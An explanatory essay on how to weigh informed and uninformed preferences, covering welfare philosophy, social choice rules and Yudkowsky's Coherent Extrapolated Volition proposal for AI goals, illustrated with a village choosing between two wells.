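# Weighing Informed and Uninformed Preferences Impartially

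## What does it mean to weigh informed and uninformed preferences?

When a group makes a choice, some members usually know more about the options than others. Some people prefer an option only because they believe something false about it or have never heard of the alternatives. The group can count these preferences the same as any others, or it can give better-informed members a larger say. Alternatively, someone can work out what everyone would want if they had the facts, and count that instead.

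Most of the arguments about which of these is fair come from philosophy and economics. Philosophers of well-being ask what is good for a person, and whether getting what you want is good for you when you want it because of a mistake. Social choice theorists study how groups turn many people's votes or preferences into one decision. Democratic theorists argue over how much say each person should have. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) brought the question into AI research by proposing that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more.

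### Actual and informed preferences

An actual preference is what a person wants given their current beliefs. An informed preference is what they want, or would want, knowing the relevant facts. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. So his actual preference is for box A and his informed preference is for box B. Both preferences come from his wish for the diamond, and they differ only because the belief about where it is differs.

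A friend who knows the diamond is in box B could help Fred by telling him, opening both boxes and letting him look, handing him box B, secretly moving the diamond into box A, or letting him make his mistake and learn from it. Most of these leave Fred with a diamond, but they treat him very differently.

Other uninformed preferences can't be corrected with a single fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He may stay a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of either alternative. He has no particular mistake to correct, but to make an informed choice he would need some grasp of what it is like to cook or garden for a living.

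Accounts differ on how much information a preference must reflect to count as informed. On the informed desire account in the same entry, the best life for a person is the one they would desire if they knew all the non-evaluative facts, meaning facts that don't already contain a judgement about what is good. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, requires less. He reserves the word "ideal" for the preferences a person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought, and counts a preference as informed if the person is able to form it from accurate information and careful judgement about the options. On this view, information comes in degrees, and how much a person needs may vary with the choice, with picking a well presumably requiring less than picking a career.

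Fumagalli also wants informed preferences to be reasonably consistent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. These preferences are circular, and learning more facts about pizza may not make them consistent.

Idealisation is any procedure that replaces a person's actual preferences with those they would have under better conditions, such as fuller information. Telling Fred where the diamond is would be a very mild case. Yudkowsky then goes to the other extreme, making Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asking what code he would want in a safe one. This Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and he might write quite different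 code depending on how those years went. The Fred who knows the diamond is in box B is close enough to the present one that people just say "Fred wants box B", but it is much less clear that today's Fred would even recognise the programmer he might become.

### Adding preferences up

Aggregation turns many people's preferences into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that takes a list of everyone's votes, called a profile, and returns a single decision. Majority rule is one example. Dictatorship is another, since its output always matches the vote of one fixed person.

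The rule that matters most for weighing preferences is the weighted sum:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here x is one of the options, and the subscripts label the people from 1 to n. u₁(x) is how much person 1 favours option x, on a scale that means the same thing for everyone, and w₁ is person 1's weight. W(x) is the total for option x, found by multiplying each person's preference by their weight and adding up the results. The winner is the option with the highest total. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling everybody's weight doubles every total and doesn't change the winner.

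The common scale requires the big assumption that one person's utility can be compared with another's. The economist Kenneth Arrow, a founder of modern social choice theory, held that such comparisons have no meaning. If he was right, there is no well-defined u to put into the sum. Amartya Sen argued that a planner who ranks outcomes by how well off people are may be justified in using such comparisons, even if a voting system should do without them.

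Weights can also be unequal for reasons unrelated to information. Suppose two people would each gain 1 unit of well-being from option A, and a third would gain 5 units from option B. If each person has one vote, A wins, for a total gain of 2, but if votes are weighted by what each voter stands to gain, B wins, for a total gain of 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brighouse and Fleurbaey with the general result that, if the aim is the largest total utility, each vote's weight should be proportional to the voter's stake. This applies to bare votes, which don't show how much anyone cares. If u already measures what each person stands to gain, equal weights are enough, because weighting by stakes would count the stakes twice.

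### Ten residents and two wells

Ten residents of a village must choose between two wells, A and B. All ten want clean water. Six want well A. The other four have read a correct report that A is contaminated, and they want B. Let u be 1 for the well a resident prefers and 0 for the other, which assumes that the choice matters equally to all ten.

| Method | Weight of each resident who has not read the report | Weight of each resident who has | Total for A | Total for B |
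|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count stated wishes | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Double the weight of the informed | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Correct everyone's beliefs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

If we count stated wishes, well A wins 6 to 4, and the village drinks contaminated water, which none of its residents wanted. If we double the weight of the informed residents' wishes, B wins 8 to 6. If we instead correct everyone's beliefs, by working out which well each resident would choose if they knew about the contamination, B wins 10 to 0.

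Doubling and correcting both select well B. Doubling changes only the w's, so the six residents still count as wanting A, but they are outweighed. Correcting changes only the u's. The six now count as wanting B because they want clean water, and someone who wants clean water and knows the truth about A would want B.

An official can double the weights without having read the report, as long as they know who has. To correct the beliefs, the official has to know that A is contaminated and how each of the six would react to finding out. Doubling is therefore easier to carry out, but its result depends more on the weight chosen and on how many residents have read the report. In this village, any weight above 1.5 tips the result to B, since 4 × 1.5 = 6. If only two residents had read the report, the count would start at 8 to 2, doubling would bring it to 8 to 4, and B would need a weight above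 4 to win. Correcting the beliefs gives B a 10 to 0 win in both cases.

In a real village, somebody would read the report out loud, which is the equivalent of opening the boxes for Fred. But when there are too many people or too little time, or when the facts take years to learn, someone has to estimate what the others would want if they knew the facts. The village case is also easy because all ten residents ultimately want the same thing. People with different values may still disagree after every false belief is corrected.

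### Four separate decisions

Anyone who designs a method like this has to decide whom to include, how to correct each person's preferences, how much weight to give each person, and how to combine the results. An argument that settles one of these questions can leave the other three open.

A village deciding whose preferences to count must consider whether to include the children, who will drink the water too. Yudkowsky's proposal, as described on Arbital, includes every human now alive and leaves out other mammals and the dead. One reason is that the living could still decide to include the others, if they would come to think that right. Another is that "everyone alive" is a simple line to draw and includes everybody who could object today. A reader commenting on the page disputes that this line is so special and lists alternatives, such as all creatures whose wishes one could plausibly work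 out, or all humans who have ever lived. The reader also suggests weighting people by their current influence in the world, which would change how much each person counts but not who is included. The two questions are easy to confuse because leaving someone out has the same effect on the sum as giving them a weight of zero.

In the village example, one fact is enough to correct a preference. Arbital also includes corrections that come from arguments and self-knowledge, where the person isn't wrong about a simple fact such as what a box contains. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes might stop after seeing how much of the motive is bitterness towards the people who wear them.

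This still leaves the choice of weights open. A designer could weight everyone equally, or weight people by their stakes, knowledge or influence. Fumagalli separates the question of how much different people's welfare should count from the question of whether informed preferences are the right measure of welfare.

The outcome also depends on the rule for combining preferences. Suppose the village required a two-thirds majority before opening any well. Six votes out of ten (60%) and the doubled count of 8 out of 14 (about 57%) would both fall short, but the corrected count of 10 out of 10 would pass. Even with full information, though, majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose the villagers know everything about three clean wells. A third of them prefer A to B to C, a third prefer B to C to A, and a third prefer C to A to B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to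 C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no well beats both of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this kind of circle in the 18th century.

### Three senses of impartiality

People who ask for an impartial method may mean any of three conditions. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if people swap names while every preference and other recorded trait stays in place. Equal weight requires multiplying every person's preference by the same number, on a common scale. Equal consideration requires that each person's good matter equally, whatever the method of counting. Doubling the weight of the preferences of the four residents who read the report violates equal weight, but it takes more argument to establish whether it also violates anonymity or equal consideration.

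### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the goal Yudkowsky proposed for a very powerful AI in 2004, when he was at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. This idealisation is called extrapolation, and the people included in it are the extrapolation base. The AI would then act where the estimated wishes agree, taking into account how strong and settled they are and how many people share them. The AI's power made the old questions pressing. A village can close a bad well and open the other one, but Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that might settle the future of the whole species. He worried that present-day morality contains errors as bad as slavery that nobody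 has noticed yet, so he wanted the AI to take account of how people's moral views would grow. He also didn't want a few programmers to take control of everyone else's future by writing in their own values, and he thought they deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky whether some rare person or group might have a much better goal than the collective. One way to act on that thought would be to give extra weight to the wise and kind. Yudkowsky strongly disliked the idea because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He wrote that even the best people might not be good enough as they are, and asked why, if they need extrapolating too, we shouldn't extrapolate everyone. In the village, that means correcting the preferences of all ten residents without counting anyone twice. He did not claim that this removed the programmers' influence, since they would still choose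 how to extrapolate and whom to include.

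## How does coherent extrapolated volition weigh people's wishes?

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition in eight clauses and gives three rough measures of how far an AI could rely on a wish, along with some rules about agreement. He never wrote a formula for combining people's wishes, so whether a better-informed person gets a larger say depends on how these parts fit together. He changed his mind about some of the rules within days.

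### The eight clauses

The definition starts with what we would want if we "knew more". Here the AI supplies missing facts, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond. The next clause, "thought faster", covers thinking better as well as longer. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, they would see and prefer a simpler way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

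"Were more the people we wished we were" is a bigger step. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and made up the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people one day. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky applies Fred's own standard and doesn't count the killing as something Fred wants.

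The fourth clause, "had grown up farther together", is there because people change each other's minds. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to estimate how people would influence one another, including in ways that make them kinder, rather than what each person would become in isolation.

Two clauses then limit what the AI acts on. It should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", so if the future depends on a decision people haven't made yet, the AI keeps the options open and waits. It should also act where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". This second clause is about agreement between people, and it mostly determines how their wishes are weighed.

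The last two clauses apply people's wishes to the procedure itself. The AI extrapolates "as we wish that extrapolated", so it checks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it works out what follows from that desire. It also interprets the result "as we wish that interpreted", which Yudkowsky takes to mean that the procedure can rewrite or replace itself. Any weights the programmers start with are therefore provisional.

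### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky called his three measures ad hoc and expected to replace them with something better.

Spread is the degree to which the AI can't predict an extrapolated wish. For example, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. The uncertainty might come from real randomness, a fact the AI doesn't have, or a calculation too large to carry out.

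Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, your wish about bananas is muddled if you would turn down a banana when given one but complain if you weren't given one.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard it explained. At medium distance, you would need a long education and a lot of argument before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, you wouldn't understand the wish at all, so you wouldn't even find it outrageous.

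Muddle is easy to mistake for ignorance. A resident who wants well A because she hasn't read the contamination report is ignorant, but her wish isn't muddled. She wants clean water and thinks A has it, and once she reads the report she wants B. A muddled resident would resent the village both for closing well A and for leaving it open, and reading the report might not change that.

Yudkowsky defines coherence as agreement between wishes that the AI has already extrapolated. The AI is supposed to work out what people would want if they were better informed, and only then check those wishes for contradictions, so nobody loses influence just because they lack information.

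Yudkowsky counts Fred as muddled if he stubbornly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. The muddle is in demanding box A and then blaming whoever hands it over, not in being wrong about the box. So people can be muddled because of their attitude to evidence, though merely lacking evidence doesn't make them so.

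The AI's own ignorance also adds to spread. If the AI has detailed records of one villager and almost none of another, its predictions of the second villager's wishes will have more spread. Spread lowers coherence, so people the AI knows little about could count for less. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might have a complete readout of each person's brain, which would shrink the difference in spread, but he also allows for an approximate model, which might not.

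### Adding up agreement

Yudkowsky announced the essay in *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004) under the title "Collective Volition". He has since explained that "coherent", in the later title, means the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that fit together.

Coherence rises as more people actively agree and falls as more actively disagree. It also rises when supporters feel more strongly or have a "more settled philosophy" behind their wish. Muddled opposition lowers it less. Yudkowsky adds that countering coherence should be easier than creating it.

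He concludes that coherence isn't a simple majority vote. A strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity, he writes, might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

He puts no numbers on strength or muddle, so the numbers in this table are invented, and so is the rule of multiplying them. Strength and clarity both run from 0 to 1, and a clarity of 1 means no muddle.

| Method of counting | The 60% | The 10% |
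|---|---|---|
| People only | 60 | 10 |
| People × strength | 60 × 0.2 = 12 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| People × strength × clarity | 60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6 | 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 |

The majority's weak feeling cuts its lead from 50 points to 2, and the discount for muddle then puts the minority ahead. With these strengths, the minority wins whenever the majority's clarity is below about 0.83 (10 ÷ 12). If instead the 60% were perfectly clear and the 10% had a clarity of 0.5, the majority would win by more, 12 to 5.

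Yudkowsky writes "countered", which is weaker than "outvoted". Ten percent of humanity might stop the AI from doing what the 60% want without having their own wishes carried out.

### Why it takes less agreement to prevent than to steer

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to listen carefully for "no". The more of the future the AI would close off, the more agreement it needs. It needs little agreement to rule out one narrow possibility, because nearly everything else stays open, but a lot to steer everyone into one.

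Distance, muddle and spread all make the AI less ready to act, and they reduce its readiness to steer the future toward an outcome more sharply than its readiness to prevent one. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the prediction is wrong, preserving cheesecakes would be a much smaller mistake than filling people's lives with them.

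Social choice theorists have a related idea, voting by veto, which Mueller introduced in 1978 to protect individuals from unfair treatment and Moulin extended to groups in 1981. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) begins with 100 people choosing between a, b and c. Sixty of them rank a first, b second and c last. The other forty rank b first, c second and a last. A majority vote picks a, which forty people rank last. Under voting by veto, each group can instead strike out a share of the options equal to its share of the population. Forty percent of three options is 1.2, so the forty can strike out one, and they remove a. Sixty percent is 1.8, so the sixty can also strike out one, and they remove c. This leaves b, which nobody ranks last.

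*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) applies a similar standard to a society divided into two opposed camps. A minority should be able to block a fraction of the options up to its share of the voters, starting with the most harmful. These vetoes depend only on the minority's size, so a lukewarm 10% can block as much as a desperate 10%, whereas the desperate group could block more under Yudkowsky's rules.

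A weakness in his version is that the same act can often count as either prevention or steering. Suppose most extrapolated people want the AI to end ageing, and a small minority strongly objects. The minority can block this fairly easily if it counts as steering, but the majority needs much less agreement to go ahead if it counts as preventing deaths. To tell the two apart, the AI needs an account of what would happen if it did nothing, and has to treat that as the default. Yudkowsky doesn't argue that this default is fair to everyone.

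### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Two days after writing the rules about coherence and influence, Yudkowsky decided that he had put them in the wrong place. He had been treating CEV both as a lasting arrangement to live under, a "Nice Place to Live", and as an initial dynamic, a first procedure that would only determine what people want and then perhaps be replaced by something better. Cautious rules suit a lasting arrangement, but in a first procedure they might make large changes so hard to agree on that everyone would be stuck with the programmers' opening attempt. For example, he says a rule of compromise is almost impossible to abolish if people have to compromise on how to abolish it.

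So he demoted the rules to "auxiliary dynamics" of the lasting arrangement. The first procedure might still include them, but only if they didn't stop it from improving itself. He left the original passage in the paper to show that he was still working out his ideas.

This leaves unclear how the first procedure would weigh wishes. Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky describes a majority vote of extrapolated wishes, for instance when a questioner asks whether CEV would protect individual rights. In a plain majority vote, the muddled 60% would beat the determined 10%. His remark about the 60% and the 10% shows how he thought about weighing, but is hard to treat as a fixed part of the design.

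An old wiki page on LessWrong (an online forum where much of this debate took place) went further and stated that Yudkowsky considered CEV, his proposal, obsolete almost immediately after publishing it. He did joke in the paper that it was already obsolete, but he withdrew only the place he had given these rules and kept the idea of asking what extrapolated humanity would want. He was still adding signed notes to Arbital's page on CEV in 2023.

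That page is more explicit about weights. The proposal it describes extrapolates everyone "with equal weight", but a few people with a strong preference can still counterbalance many with a weak one. For example, most people probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be enough to prevent it. In the version that relies on bargaining, the group would have to use up some of its influence to do so.

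Arbital doesn't mention giving less weight to the wishes of people whose preferences are muddled. It advises finding some way to help the person with circular pizza preferences anyway. You could offer all three toppings at once and see which one they take, or let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. With enough brainpower, you could also work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. This helps with one muddled person but doesn't settle how much that person's wishes should count against somebody else's.

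### Is discounting muddle the same as favouring the wise?

Yudkowsky refused to give the wise and kind a larger vote because he saw that as disenfranchising everyone else. Yet his coherence rules let a clear-headed minority counter a muddled majority, which also appears to give some people less of a say.

The two positions are easier to reconcile because the discount for muddle applies only to a particular wish, while a weight for wisdom increases a person's say on every question. Someone with contradictory wishes about pizza can have a perfectly clear wish about wells, and that wish counts in full. People aren't ranked, and anonymity is preserved because the result would be the same if two people swapped only their names.

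Equal weight is less certain, because the discount could mean two things. It may measure how much a person wants something on balance. Suppose someone's feelings about a proposal have a total strength of 0.2, with 0.15 in favour and 0.05 against. On balance they favour it by 0.10, the same number as 0.2 × 0.5 in the table. The muddle is then already part of u, the measure of how much the person favours the option, and every w can stay the same. Alternatively, when two people favour the proposal equally on balance, the AI may trust one of them less for being conflicted, which changes w and violates equal weight. Yudkowsky doesn't choose between these meanings, but the first fits much better with his objection to disenfranchisement.

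Two other parts of the rules bring back some of what he rejected. One is the bonus for a "more settled philosophy". Wise people may have settled views, but fanatics have them too, and a thoughtful person who sees both sides of a question may never settle. The bonus rewards dogmatism if extrapolation only partly works, though extrapolation that fully works should weaken a fanatic's certainty before the AI measures it.

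The other is distance. The less someone knows today, the further their current view usually is from their informed one. A hunter-gatherer's extrapolated opinion about AI code is much more distant than a programmer's. If the AI discounted each person's wish by its distance, people who are already well informed would have more say about what to build, even though everyone had received the same facts. Yudkowsky leaves distance out of his definition of coherence and brings it in only when he discusses how strongly the AI should act on what people agree about. The most natural reading is that the AI should act less strongly on a distant proposal as a whole, whoever supports it.

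He also doesn't permanently rule out weighting wishes by wisdom. Extrapolated humanity might choose it, although a majority would then have to decide what counts as wisdom. He objects to programmers building in their own answer.

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a 2011 LessWrong post, argues against the refusal. It proposes extrapolating a small group, such as Nobel Prize winners other than Peace Prize winners. The post considers disenfranchisement "a drop in the ocean" compared with the joy and suffering at stake. It also argues that scanning seven billion brains may be impractical, and that a select group would have less muddle and spread, making a usable answer easier to get.

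The practical point about scanning is fair. The argument about muddle is weaker because it relies on similar people having fewer conflicting goals, which reduces disagreement between people but doesn't make any of them less self-contradictory. A programmer can always produce more agreement by leaving out those who disagree. One reader pointed out that Nobel winners stand out mainly for their intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to give everybody. The proposal makes most sense for someone who doubts that extrapolation will work well, and the post presents it partly as insurance in case it doesn't.

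### Should the AI extrapolate first or combine first?

Yudkowsky's plan is to extrapolate each person's wishes and then look for agreement. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argued that the first step makes the second harder. He compares a fundamentalist Christian, a strong Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being. You couldn't tell from their ideologies who is rude or kind in daily life, but you could better predict how they vote and where they donate. Their ideologies would matter most if each could redesign the universe, and one person's ideal universe would usually be hellish for the others.

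Armstrong argues that becoming "more the people we wished we were" pushes people towards these grand ideals, on which they differ most. He suggests combining humanity's wishes first and then extrapolating the result.

Suppose everyone in the village agrees today that a field by the river should stay open to all. If they spent years studying and improving themselves, half would want a temple there and half would want a nature reserve closed to people. An AI that extrapolates each person's wishes before combining them finds no agreement about the field, while an AI that combines their wishes first starts from the shared wish to keep it open.

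Combining first works badly in the two wells case, though. If the AI combines the residents' choices before correcting anyone's beliefs, the mistake about A becomes part of the combined wish. The AI could avoid this by combining the deeper wish for clean water, which all ten share. But then it must already be able to separate what people ultimately want from what they want by mistake, which was a large part of the purpose of extrapolation. It is also hard to say what extrapolating a combined wish would involve, because a combined wish can't learn a fact or wish that it hated people less, as Fred can. Armstrong doesn't describe a procedure for it.

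Yudkowsky addressed a similar worry in 2004, when people asked him how the AI would force wishes to agree. He replied that it wouldn't, and that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent. But he expected extrapolation to remove many disagreements, because some come from factual mistakes, poor thinking, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also argued that hatred tends to cancel out while love adds up. For example, Indians who hate Pakistan and Pakistanis who hate India have opposing wishes, but Gandhi's love for everyone supports the same wishes as Martin Luther King's. Hatred cancels best when the two sides are about equally strong, so if a large group hates a small one, much of the hatred remains.

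Armstrong's readers disagreed about whether extrapolation would bring people closer to agreement. One argued that cooperation has grown through history, so agreement should be easier if the AI extrapolates people's thinking first. Another answered that CEV is an algorithm and doesn't continue historical trends. A third suggested that extrapolated people would picture living in each possible world in concrete detail, so the abstract ideals that divide them would matter less. That seems the best reply to Armstrong, since his argument depends on people holding on to those ideals once they consider the details. But both arguments are still guesses about what people would do.

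Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try two different orders for the steps. It would stop at the first version that gives a coherent answer, with a human check at the end. If neither order worked, it should give up. Arbital warns against going much further than this, because a team that tried a dozen definitions until one passed would probably end up with the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

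## Why should what people would want with more information count at all?

Whichever order the AI follows, it acts on wishes that people don't yet have. Anyone who dislikes the result can ask why those wishes should count when people already have wishes of their own.

The easiest place to start is with Fred, who asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gives four reasons for thinking that whoever hands Fred box A isn't really helping him:

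1. Fred would be disappointed by box A and happier with box B.
2. If he chose A, he would look back and wish he had chosen B. If he chose B, he would be satisfied with his choice.
3. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and asked for A only because he guessed that A was that box.
4. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

All four favour box B, so it hardly matters here which is right. Fred's end (what he wants for its own sake) is having the diamond, and picking a box is only his means of getting it. Which of the four is right matters a great deal when learning something would change Fred's ends as well as his means.

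### Do the four reasons support changing what Fred ultimately wants?

The third reason supports correcting only Fred's means. It relies on a wish he has today, so it doesn't require imagining a better version of him. But it doesn't apply to the monk who has never had a concept of gardening, unless he already has some deeper wish that gardening would serve.

The reasons about happiness and regret could support changing a person's ends, but they would support far too many such changes. Suppose someone gave Fred a drug that made him love empty boxes. He would be happy with box A and would not regret his choice, but hardly anyone would say the drug had helped him get what he wanted.

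The fourth reason applies to both means and ends, because it doesn't depend on how the knowledge would change Fred's choice. He might learn of a better way to reach a goal he already has, or learn something that makes him stop wanting that goal. We need more argument to show that what he would choose should count in both cases.

Yudkowsky discusses Fred's plan to kill Steve, which a less hateful Fred would regret. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would think of this regret in the same way as Fred's regret at opening an empty box.

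But what Fred would regret depends on how he is modified. A more hateful Fred might regret letting Steve live. Less hatred is the right direction because Fred already hopes to stop hating people. So this argument, like the third reason, depends on a wish he has today, though this wish is about what kind of person to be. It is a good argument for changing people's ends when they already want them changed, but a much weaker one when they don't.

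It can also be hard to tell means from ends. Fred may want the diamond only to sell it, and the money only to impress his neighbours. People often don't know which of their wants serve other wants, so even a helper who intends to correct only Fred's means needs some theory of what he ultimately wants.

### Brandt, Railton and Harsanyi

Philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone proposed CEV. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, and not for moral reasons, that option is better for them. Three later writers turned this into more exact conditions.

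In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" or be produced by it. In this process, a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. The test doesn't require omniscience, because the relevant facts are those that current science and public evidence support. Nobody may use praise, rewards or loaded language to influence the person.

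Brandt argued that people acquire many of their desires through some kind of mistake. For example, a man who grew up poor may want to hoard money long after he has plenty. If the desire fades when he keeps picturing his real situation, it depended on his losing sight of the facts. If it survives, it is rational by Brandt's test, even if others find it odd.

Learning more can change people's ultimate aims, but this test doesn't check whether it gives them a good reason to change. For example, vividly picturing everyone's digestion might put you off dinner parties for life, but that wouldn't mean you had been wrong to enjoy them.

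Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) defines a person's good as what they would want themselves to want, or to pursue, if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self acts as an adviser, so what matters is what it wants for the uninformed self, which may differ from what it wants for itself. For example, someone who knew every street in a city would have no use for a map, but would still want their lost present self to have one.

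In another of Railton's examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Railton uses an informed version of the same person because, as Sobel reports, he thinks it would be "intolerably alienating" if what was good for someone had no connection to what could move them.

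The economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences show in what people do, and may depend on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones a person would have if they had all the relevant facts, always reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. In Fumagalli's terms, true preferences are ideal, not merely informed.

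Harsanyi held that only a person's own preferences can settle what is good for them. But he also found it absurd that we should be as obliged to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. He reconciled the two by saying that an irrational want conflicts with something the same person wants more deeply. This is much like the third reason for giving Fred box B, although Harsanyi's condition goes further than his argument supports, since perfect information might change the deeper wants too. Of the three accounts, his is the closest to CEV in purpose, because he wanted to sum the true preferences of everyone in society, leaving out antisocial preferences.

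The accounts differ in how they would treat the monk's case. Brandt would ask whether the monk's desire to stay could survive repeated, vivid thoughts of life as a cook or a gardener. Harsanyi would ask which life he would prefer if he had all the facts and were thinking clearly. Railton would ask what the monk, if fully informed, would want his present self to do. The answer might be to stay, because leaving the only home he has ever known would be too hard on him now.

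### Enoch's challenge

Brandt, Railton and Harsanyi all connect what is good for people to what they want. Subjectivism is the view that things are good for a person because that person wants them. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why a subjectivist should look beyond what people already want.

If you want to know the time, it makes sense to replace a dying battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and you wouldn't have that reason to replace the battery.

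Someone who thinks gardening is good for the monk whether or not he wants it can say that information matters because it helps the monk see that gardening is good for him. A subjectivist thinks that things are good for the monk because he wants them. On that view, his wants can't be inaccurate about what is good for him, so it is unclear why better-informed wants should have more authority.

The obvious reason to count informed desires is that they give more sensible results. Enoch objects that this looks like adjusting the theory to produce answers that people already believed for some other reason. He accepts one response, which is to admit that our ordinary ideas about value are confused and offer informed desire as a replacement. Sobel points out that several leading defenders, including Brandt and Railton, were doing just that, so the objection is weaker against them than it first appears.

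Sobel also argues that a desire formed in ignorance is "in a sense" for the option as falsely imagined. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, and doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is quite different from the real one. She needs more information to find out whether she wants the marriage she would actually get.

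He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream you like best. The testers clean your palate between flavours, make sure you are equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win, so they aren't rigging the test to get an answer they already believe. The test tracks an independent fact about what each flavour tastes like to you, and nobody has to assume that one of them is the correct favourite.

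Enoch had also argued that the motive for subjectivism is to connect a person's good with the person as they actually are, which would favour actual desires. Sobel answers that a good can suit you before you know about it. If you would love butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, that already connects it to you. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and they regard the desires they form after hearing the answer as their own. Enoch was not convinced, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

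Sobel's answer gives a good reason to count what people would want with more information about their options, but it justifies only that part of CEV. "Knew more" gives Fred a more accurate picture of his options, whereas "were more the people we wished we were" changes Fred himself, which might just give him a different preference. Sobel accepts that his answer doesn't support an idealisation that can't give the person an accurate forecast, and both he and Connie Rosati have doubted that one person could ever have such a forecast of every possible life.

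### Can a desire theory do without better conditions?

Some philosophers think subjectivists should count only the desires people actually have. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, counts only those for things wanted for their own sake. Fred never wanted box A for its own sake, and his disappointment on opening it is only a sign of that. On this view, we can recommend box B without appealing to what a better-informed Fred would want.

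Eden Lin's *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2018) takes a different route. On the view Lin describes, whether something is good for you depends on your attitude to it in the world where you get it. Take Sobel's example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after tasting it. In the world where they eat the pineapple they like it, so it is good for them there. In the world where the woman marries her sweetheart, she presumably stops wanting to be married to him. No fully informed self comes into it. (Lin is not a subjectivist, and argues against the whole family of theories in *Against Welfare Subjectivism*.)

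This view is simpler than imagining someone who knows everything, but it has trouble with the drug that makes Fred love empty boxes. If he gets box A and the drug, he is delighted with the empty box, so the view seems to count it as good for him. Dale Dorsey argues for the opposite position, that subjectivism does require idealisation, but not the kind most subjectivists have in mind.

The dispute matters less for choices like Fred's between the boxes. Even if only his actual desires count, someone who wants to satisfy them still needs to know where the diamond is, and can use that information without revising Fred's preferences. But when information would change what someone wants for its own sake, the life that best satisfies their actual desires may be quite different from the one that best satisfies their informed desires.

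### Are extrapolated values the true ones?

The same disagreement arose in a 2012 online argument about CEV. One side called extrapolated values a person's true values and their present values approximations, sometimes very bad and corrupted ones. The other side answered that the only interesting thing about values is who holds them, and that nobody today holds the extrapolated ones.

The defender of extrapolated values then said that these values are special because they would stay consistent under unlimited knowledge and intelligence. The critic pointed out that the values of an AI that wants only to make paperclips could pass the same test. This seems right, since consistency alone doesn't make values good or make them yours.

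The critic also worried about people who would have to live in a world arranged around values they don't share. The defender expected them to change as they learned more, and to become happier as a result. But some people explicitly value keeping their faith whatever the evidence. The defender was prepared to ignore the real-world preferences of anyone whose mind was that incompatible with the truth, and suggested making them happy in a simulation instead.

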